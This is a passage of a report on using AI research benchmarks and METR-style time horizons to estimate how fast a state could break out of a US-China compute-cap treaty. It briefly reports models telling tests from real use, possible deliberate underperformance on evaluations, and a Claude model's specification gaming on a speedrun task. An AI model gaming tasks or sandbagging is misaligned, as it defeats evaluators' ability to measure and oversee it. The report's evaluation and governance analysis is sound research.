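# Measuring AI research automation to predict breakout from an AI agreement

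## Breakout from a compute cap and why research automation bears on it

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the compute that a state may own or use to develop artificial intelligence. Compute means the chips used to train, test and run AI models, and the running time on those chips. Several research groups have proposed that the United States and China agree on such limits, mostly because they fear that AI far more capable than people would escape human control or give one side a decisive military advantage. No such agreement is in force. Chips suit a treaty better than ideas do because inspectors can count them, only a few firms can make them, and training a leading model takes thousands of them.

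A breakout is a state's advance in AI capability beyond what an agreement allows, whether in secret or in the open. Breakout time is the number of months from the start of a breakout until it yields a decisive gain. The terms come from nuclear arms control, where breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set its limits on centrifuges and uranium to extend that time to about a year. The deal let Iran keep an enrichment programme while giving the other parties time to notice a breakout and respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies the term to AI, defining it as the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain AI activities, probably in violation of an agreement.

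Detecting a breakout is of little use if the other side has no time left to respond. The response window is the breakout time minus the time the other side needs to act after discovering the breakout. If a breakout takes twelve months and the other side needs two months to restart its own programme, it has to discover the breakout within the first ten. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of AI treaties, Gan (2026) cites as a precedent a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the treaty on long-range nuclear arms then under negotiation. That assessment separated the problem of collecting information from the problems of judging whether cheating mattered strategically and having countermeasures ready in time.

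AI research automation means AI systems doing work that human AI researchers and engineers would otherwise do. On one view, the best predictor of how long a state would take to break out of a compute cap is how much AI research its models can automate, and the more they can automate, the shorter the breakout time would be.

### Two proposed agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The upper threshold is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Outside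 monitored facilities, nobody could assemble more computing power than a cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task.

The other proposal is Plan A, which a group of forecasters published in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends it through a year-by-year story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Chips go to data centres that both sides audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, the team thinks inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, so a secret breakout would have to start from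 the other 1.5%.

Unlike a plain compute cap, Plan A holds back software and lets hardware grow. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, works out from the scenario's figures that hardware would grow roughly a hundredfold up to 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. The Plan A team chose this approach because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects, as a member of the team explains in *Additional research for Plan A*. Forethought leans the other way and would begin by freezing hardware and letting software advance slowly, because whoever breaks the deal inherits all those chips along with a public stock of banned algorithms. It is worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems and compress years of progress into months or less. The Plan A team estimates that ten times the compute makes such an explosion about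 five times faster. If so, a collapse of the deal in 2033 would set off an explosion 25 times faster than a collapse in 2030 would.

Neither proposal is near adoption. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. The Plan A team member says Plan A probably won't happen because it depends on the American government changing course.

### The argument and its contested premises

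Research matters to a state with capped chips because better software lets it get more capability from the same hardware. Scher and colleagues start from the historical trend that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, meaning that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three. After three years at this pace, a training run at the legal limit of 10^24 operations would match one that had needed 27 times as many. A single advance can also bring a large gain. They use an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, raised efficiency by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Their treaty therefore bans research as well as large training runs.

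Other writers on compute caps take the same view. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that a limit on training compute would not pause AI development, even if it were set below current practice, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold at which a policy stops working because too many actors can get enough chips to violate the agreement.

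From here the argument for research automation needs several more steps. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. The agreement caps every party's chips at the same level.
2. With chips capped, further progress depends on algorithms.
3. Algorithms come from research work and from experiments.
4. AI systems can supply the research work.
5. Extra research work can stand in for extra experiments. (Contested.)
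6. Tests reveal how much real research a model can do. (Contested.)
7. One state can run such tests on a rival's models. (Contested.)
8. So the state whose models do more of the research breaks out faster, and its rivals can tell in advance.

Premise 1, that the two states have the same chips, is an idealisation. The draft treaty limits the size of a training run but leaves national stocks of chips unequal. In Plan A, the United States still holds 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. The Plan A team also estimates that if China began a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The premise is still useful because if two states had the same chips, any difference in their breakout times would have to come from something other than chips.

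Premise 4 has the best support. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the AI company Anthropic on the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is a problem for the draft treaty, which restricts training but lets existing models keep running. Scher and colleagues accept that a model able to automate much of AI development would require controls on its use too, and they intend the halt to start before anyone trains such a model. With the share at 26% and rising, there may be little time left to do that.

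Premise 5 is the first doubtful one. Researchers need experimental compute, which is used to try out ideas rather than for final training runs. Automated researchers also need inference compute, which is used to run finished models, including the models that do the research. A cap limits both. A state could have a million AI researchers and still have most of them waiting for chips to test their ideas on. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale, or better methods of extrapolation may make them sufficient, and nobody yet has the data to settle the question.

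Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the work researchers get done, before accounting for compute limits. The research speed multiplier is the factor by which AI speeds up overall progress in AI capability, after accounting for all limits. In an invented example, AI lets a laboratory's staff do five times as much coding, analysis and planning, but the queue for chips stays as long as before, and the laboratory's models improve twice as fast. Its labour uplift is five and its research speed multiplier is two. Breakout time depends on the research speed multiplier. Anthropic's 26% is a share of work rather than either of these factors, and converting it to labour uplift requires knowing how much more work got done in total.

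Premise 6 concerns the measuring instruments. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled people. Another is a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or Anthropic's version of it (AECI). Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, doubt that benchmark results carry over directly to real laboratories. Existing tests mostly cover software engineering and barely measure the ability to choose which ideas to pursue, and a model that does well on a test may still fit badly into a working team. A score also depends on elicitation, the effort, tools and compute that a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability, so a tester who makes little effort will underestimate the model. Even a careful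 tester may do so, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could leave dangerous abilities undetected.

All of this assumes that the tester has the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider what one country would need in order to evaluate another's model. The inspectors would have to be sure they had the right model, and the procedure would have to protect both countries' secrets, possibly on chips that are not secure against a determined government. Even then, the test would cover only models the rival had declared, and the model that matters in a secret breakout would be undeclared.

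The claim that research automation is the best predictor of breakout speed combines arguments from several sources, none of which makes the claim itself. Scher and colleagues suggest that AI that automates AI development could make up for limits on hardware. The Plan A team considers secret projects much more worrying if the deal comes after AI has automated coding. Chan and colleagues add that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. In Gan's model, the same compute produces research ten times as fast when AI surpasses human scientists in every field as when it has only automated machine-learning engineering.

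These are reasons to think that research automation matters, but they do not show that it is the best predictor of breakout. That depends on how much states differ in it. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. If two rivals differ by only that much in research automation, another difference, such as how many chips each has hidden, could easily matter more.

### Three endpoints

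Breakout time runs until a decisive gain, but "decisive" could mean at least three things. The meaning an assessor chooses changes what they must predict.

In the case that Gan works out in most detail, two states pause, one of them six months ahead, and the follower secretly resumes. In the baseline version, the follower catches up after 12 months. At the start, about 81% of its progress comes from diffusion, the flow of methods, model outputs or weights from a leading developer to a follower. Because the follower is mostly copying at this stage, a test of how well its models do original research would miss the main source of its early progress. The test becomes more informative as the gap closes and there is less left to copy. These figures come from a model whose assumptions Gan took largely from the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured the 81%. Catching up also may not be decisive.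 In the same model, even if the follower overtakes the leader during the leader's 36-month pause, the leader restarts and is first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

Gaining a decisive lead over an equal is a different problem. When two states pause at the same capability, whichever cheats is immediately ahead, so what matters is how far ahead it can get before the other responds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable when it is harder for a defector to build a large lead, because the defector can then expect to gain less. A defector with no one ahead to copy has to rely on its own research and chips, so research automation should predict its speed best in this case, if the two sides' chips really are equal. Nobody knows how large a lead is decisive, so Gan tries several values. Under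 the baseline assumptions, an agreement between equals cannot begin if a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is enough, but it can last almost two years if a decisive lead takes eighteen months' worth.

Someone worried chiefly about an intelligence explosion would instead use full automation of AI research as the endpoint, the point at which AI systems do all of it. Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns to research effort then stayed at the rate historical data suggest, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. With this endpoint, though, the predictor and the outcome are both measured by the share of research that is automated. A state whose models do 80% of the research is by definition nearer to full automation than one whose models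 do 20%, but that doesn't show how long the remaining stretch will take, and the tasks left until last may be the hardest to automate.

In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the Plan A team estimates that a secret project would have about a 10% chance of reaching a later milestone, AI that outperforms top human experts across the board, before 2040 without being detected. The estimate assumes that the project has about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal, and that it starts before AI has automated coding.

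## Testing models on AI research tasks

An assessor can test how much AI research a state's models can do by giving them research tasks. An AI research benchmark is a set of such tasks with fixed rules and fixed scoring, so the assessor can give the same tasks to each new model and compare the results. Premise 6 of the argument is that these scores show how much real research a model can do.

### The parts of a benchmark

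In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released RE-Bench to test research engineering. This is the practical side of AI research: writing, running and speeding up machine-learning code. RE-Bench has seven open-ended tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip. On each task, the starting solution provided scores 0 and a strong expert solution scores 1, so a solution better than the expert's scores above 1.

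METR had human experts attempt the same tasks for eight hours at a time, as a baseline for the models' scores. About a quarter of these attempts reached a score of 1, so a model that scores 1 has done better than most experts do in eight hours.

The time budget matters as much as the baseline. An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running code and reading the results. With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents, which had found the easy improvements quickly and then stalled.

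Elicitation can change a score just as much. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the real software problems in a benchmark using a simple scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools). With the best public scaffold, the same model solved 62.2%. An assessor with the simple scaffold would have missed almost half of what the model could do. Underestimating a rival's models is dangerous because it means overestimating how long its breakout would take.

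### One task from start to score

NanoGPT is a small program for training language models, and since May 2024 volunteers have competed to make it train faster. One version of the contest counts seconds, and another counts training steps, which are updates to the model. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 study by Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power, tested 18 leading models on the step-counting version.

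The agent has to train a model with 124 million parameters until its validation loss falls below 3.28. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. The agent starts with a training script that needs 3,290 steps and a machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips. It can change the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters), the schedule of the updates, the initial values and some other settings. It has no internet access. It is told that a better method exists but has to find one by itself. The best human entry needs 2,600 steps.

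From there the agent repeatedly makes a change, trains the model, checks the loss, and keeps or drops the change. Training is partly random, so a lucky run can look like an improvement. To claim a record, the agent has to train the model eight times from random starting points it can't alter, and a checking program accepts the claim only if the average loss is below 3.27859. That threshold is slightly stricter than the target, and a recipe would pass by luck alone only about once in a thousand times.

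The score is the share of the gap between the starting script and the human record that the agent closes:

Score = (3,290 − steps needed) / (3,290 − 2,600)

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reduced the step count to 2,726 after 8.7 days and 811 experiments. It removed 564 steps, compared with 690 for the best human entry, for a score of 81.7%. The table shows this result and five others from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, with the 24-hour scores calculated from its step counts.

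| Model | Fewest steps | Gap closed | Days taken | Gap closed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 | 40.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 | 35.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 | 8.1% |

Small differences in the table could be due to chance, because two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps, or about 8 percentage points, apart after 24 hours. The 24-hour scores therefore don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Opus 4.8. Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was about twice the typical gap between runs. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising, so the scores reflect a model's best work rather than its typical work.

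The models mostly had the same ideas, but the better models ran better experiments. They reran experiments with borderline results before deciding, and retried discarded ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

The experiments would also be easy to hide. They ran on eight H200s, which calculate about as fast as eight H100s, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave a cluster twice that size unmonitored. But the agents ran on other chips, at the AI companies that offer them, and Fable 5 processed about 800 million tokens (words or pieces of words) during its run. A state working in secret would also need chips to run the agents.

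Another complication is that agents may score better when they can copy others' work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had both beaten the human baseline of 2,990 steps, with Opus reaching 2,930. They had used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours. In August, GPT-5.5 ran 185 experiments without internet access and reached only 3,234 steps. Prime Intellect suspected that agents in its earlier experiments had concentrated too much on other contestants' submissions. Both the budget and the internet access changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. But it does show that one model can look superhuman or fairly weak at the same task. A state that could copy a leader would be closer to the May conditions.

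### Replication and developers' own tests

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, directly tests whether an agent can copy research. The agent gets a published machine-learning paper and has to write the code from scratch and reproduce the results. An AI grader checks the work against a long list of small requirements. The best model tested at the benchmark's release scored 21%. On a smaller set of papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning doctorates scored 41% after 48 hours. Replication may be the more relevant skill when a state is catching up, because in Gan's model the follower makes most of its early progress by copying.

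Models also did poorly at this on NanoGPT in 2025. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether they could reproduce improvements people had already made, given hints ranging from pseudocode to a paper-like description. The best reasoning models of the time struggled even with detailed hints. In 2026, Fable 5 closed four-fifths of the gap without hints. The two tests differ, so the improvement can't be measured exactly, but it is clearly large.

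Developers run their own tests on a model before releasing it and publish the results in technical documents called system cards. These tests are often smaller than the public ones. Prime Intellect notes that Anthropic has its models optimise a small model on a machine without graphics chips, and that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the NanoGPT task with a single H100 for less than a day. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of Anthropic's research tests, so Anthropic had to ask its own researchers instead whether the model could replace a junior colleague.

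All of these tests have the AI working alone, but in real laboratories people and AI work together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups had AI, this figure is closer to what an assessor comparing two states needs, the advantage of one side's researchers over the other's when both have AI, than to the labour uplift of Fable 5 over unaided work. A pilot with a single task is too little evidence to base a treaty on, but the design would be easy to repeat with an American and a Chinese model.

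### What people and AI achieve for the same money

A score at a fixed time limit doesn't account for the cost of the work. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that does, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR ran a trial on the version of the NanoGPT contest that is scored by training time. Using two prolific contestants' estimates of their own hours, along with other evidence, METR calculated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% cut in training time. At $150 an hour, that work costs about $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then had six models start from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and gave each a budget of up to $10,000 over five days.

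GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when METR checked it. Claude Opus 4.8 made an improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 made one of about 1%, giving them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. At METR's estimated rate of human progress, a person with $10,000 would have achieved 4%. The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human progress. If a 1% improvement by humans costs $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

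A cost-based measure works well for a state under a compute cap because automated researchers use the capped chips. Two models with the same score could differ tenfold in the chips they need, and under a cap the one that needs fewer would get far more research done. In most of METR's runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost and running the agents made up the rest, so nearly all the money went to chip time. The two human contestants set 25 records between them and each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips. One of them told METR that ideas were the bottleneck.

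If a cap made chips two and a half times as expensive, the agent's work would cost two and a half times as much, while the person's would cost about the same. Relative to the agent, this is like cutting the price of human progress from $2,500 to $1,000. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 at the old chip prices, or $300 at the new ones, less than a tenth of what it was. At least for this task and this model, scarce chips favour a state with good human engineers over one with good automated researchers. This counts against the claim that research automation is the best predictor of breakout speed.

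Several things could weaken this conclusion. METR gave each agent continuous access to 32 chips and thinks the agents wasted many of them, although it doubts that using chips more efficiently would lengthen the horizons much. It also tested agents without human help, and a team of people and agents might do better than either alone. Newer models are stronger too, and Fable 5 closed twice as much of the gap on Prime Intellect's task as Opus 4.8 did. If agents eventually beat people at every budget, the expenditure horizon will no longer exist, but an assessor could still compare models by how much progress each makes per chip-hour.

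### Research that is hard to score

On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. They concluded that these abilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR gives models a large suite of tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The new version of the suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require judgement.

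In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The philosophy task is only loosely related to AI research, but designing evaluations is part of METR's ordinary work, and its staff know what a useful one looks like. Models that do well at speeding up training code failed at a related task where nobody could write down the scoring rule in advance.

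Newsroom America links the difference to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. The method works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The value of a new research direction may take months to become clear, which makes it hard to train a model to choose one. Assessors also prefer tasks that a program can score, so benchmarks tend to test the abilities that are easiest to train. A high score may therefore be little evidence of how well a model can do the rest of research.

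The NanoGPT results support the same conclusion. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs, and every winning ingredient resembled a published one. It couldn't tell whether this was a limit of the models or of the task. The weaker models were also bad at debugging. Some took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad, and Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of errors in its own code. Stronger models could do better. When an optimizer failed badly, Kimi K3 built a small test problem, found the fault and repaired it, though the repaired version still performed worse than the standard method.

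Models can also raise their scores with tricks that are useless elsewhere. METR asked the maintainer of the NanoGPT contest to review the agents' improvements. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas but described them as mostly "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. The maintainer would have rejected some as too closely fitted to the target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the required loss. In a related test, models train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip as quickly as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 achieved a state-of-the-art time but also engaged in specification gaming, meeting the letter of the task while defeating its purpose.

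Small tasks can still produce important methods, such as the optimizer Muon, which came out of the NanoGPT contest and which developers have since adopted widely. But people invented Muon, and no agent has yet found anything comparable in the contest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows that AI could get rapidly better at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement, which would limit overall progress. In that case, a state trying to break out with AI that scored high on NanoGPT would make quick gains at first, then slow down when it needed new ideas.

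### Saturation and forecasts

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. This is a particular problem for an arms-control assessor, who needs an upper limit on what a rival's models can do, because a perfect score gives only a lower limit. A low score on a hard test can give an upper limit, provided the tester drew out the model's full abilities and the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. Harder tests are slow and expensive to make because they need new human baselines. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or $480,000 in wages at METR's rate of $150 an hour. New models might saturate the test before the baselines were ready.

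Forecasting could give an assessor more warning. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to predict how highly users would rate future models in a public comparison, and then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores. Using RE-Bench results from eight models, they forecast an average score of 0.73 by January 2026 and 1 (the expert baseline) around December 2026.

Evidence from early 2026 suggests progress was at least this fast. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete more than 80% of the tasks in METR's main suite, which METR had first assembled partly from RE-Bench, and it had reached the top of Anthropic's own research tests. Neither result is an average RE-Bench score, so they don't show how far off the forecast of 0.73 was. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, if anything, because METR had put little effort into elicitation and the forecasting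 method ignored gains from letting models think for longer.

The forecast's bigger weakness is its wide range. The 95% interval for reaching the expert baseline ran from August 2025 to May 2033, almost eight years. If a breakout takes about a year, such an imprecise forecast is little help in deciding how many months of warning the other side needs.

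## Measuring how long a task a model can complete

Benchmark scores are hard to compare. For example, an average of 0.73 on RE-Bench and 82% of the gap on NanoGPT measure different things. A time horizon puts models on a single scale based on how long tasks take skilled people, from seconds to weeks. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and has revised its set of tasks twice since.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

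*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip, takes about eight hours.

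The current method, which METR describes in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt can't dominate. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating.
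3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at any task length. It uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has this form, where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

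ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here is an example with invented results. A model attempts five tasks of each length, six times each.

| Task length | Successes in 30 runs | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 27 | 90% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 24 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 20 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 15 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 10 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 6 | 20% | 20% |

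The best fit has h at two hours and b at about 0.69, so the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The odds are even at two hours, two to one at one hour, and four to one, or an 80% chance of success, at 30 minutes. This model therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. For the real models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

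A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of completing any particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, whose measured horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts would have helped only with the last group.

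Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more to a state attempting a breakout depends on how easily it can check the work. A 50% success rate is good enough when a failed attempt shows up at once, as when code doesn't run. The 80% horizon is the better guide when the state needs a large training run to detect failure, because each failed attempt then uses up scarce chips.

### Horizons from 2019 to 2026

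In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought growth might have sped up in 2024.

METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, with 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more. The estimated doubling time of the time horizon since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, because the old set gave 165 and 109 days for the same two periods.

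The table gives some of the January estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR gets the confidence intervals by repeating the calculation many times with randomly redrawn tasks and runs. It corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, so the January figures may be slightly off.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
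|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | 3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, covers the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. It reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, this length would grow about tenfold during a twelve-month breakout.

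### When models outrun the tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model succeeded on most of the tasks METR had. Suppose a new model succeeds on 80% of the eight-hour tasks in the invented example, and those are the longest available. Its 80% horizon is eight hours, but its 50% horizon is longer than any available task, so the estimate depends on how steeply the curve falls beyond eight hours. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, the 50% horizon is 32 hours. If they fall to a quarter, it is 16 hours. The results on shorter tasks provide little evidence of which is right, because the model passes nearly all of them.

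The few long tasks also have the least reliable lengths. People had timed only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and the lengths of the rest were estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

This is a serious problem for an arms-control assessor, because the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 12 times the bottom, or more than three and a half doublings. At the recent pace, that much progress takes over a year, which may be longer than the entire breakout.

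The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis treating human times as uncertain, whereas METR treats them as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Counting the attempts in which people failed would lengthen horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. Testing this requires data that METR hasn't released.

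Equal multiples of human time may not be equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fits a flexible curve rather than a straight line to the relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The fast growth of horizons through that range was partly a result of measuring ability in human time.

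### How the test budget changes the horizon

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much a horizon depends on test-time compute, the compute an agent may use while working on a task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best 80% horizon on a set of cybersecurity tasks from roughly two hours to 14 hours. One model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. No model could complete a simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

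A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise almost in proportion to the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. An agent that runs out of tokens is counted as failing, even if it was on the way to succeeding. Newer models make better use of a large number of tokens, so a low limit also understates how fast the length of task that models can complete is growing. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

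Extra compute helps most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On a benchmark of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. Optimising a training program resembles the tasks an agent can check, while choosing a research direction is probably closer to the health questions.

So two states could have the same model and still differ sevenfold in the length of task they can complete, because one can use 20 times as much computing power on each attempt. Testing with a small budget is another form of weak elicitation, and it misleads most about a breakout, when the rival might use most of its chips for research. AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports a curve, which an assessor could read at the budget available to the rival. The budget should be measured in chip-hours rather than tokens, because a large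 model uses more computing power per token than a small one.

Under a compute cap, a state also has to choose between attempting more tasks and attempting longer ones. A state whose chips can produce 50 billion tokens a day (an invented figure) could make 20,000 attempts at 2.5 million tokens each or 1,000 attempts at 50 million. If a week-long task needs several billion tokens, the state could attempt only a dozen or so a day, which makes a model's ability to complete such long tasks less useful to it.

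### Forecasting horizons when compute stops growing

An agreement has to last for years, so its designers need to know how horizons would grow under a cap. For a world without a cap, Kwa and colleagues extended the old trend and projected that models would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. That now looks late, because two more doublings at 3.6 months each would take models from a working week to nearly a month by mid-2027.

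Forecasts over shorter periods have also been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra expected a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours, or one working week. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to forecast horizons when compute grows more slowly. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, which need experimental compute E:

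growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

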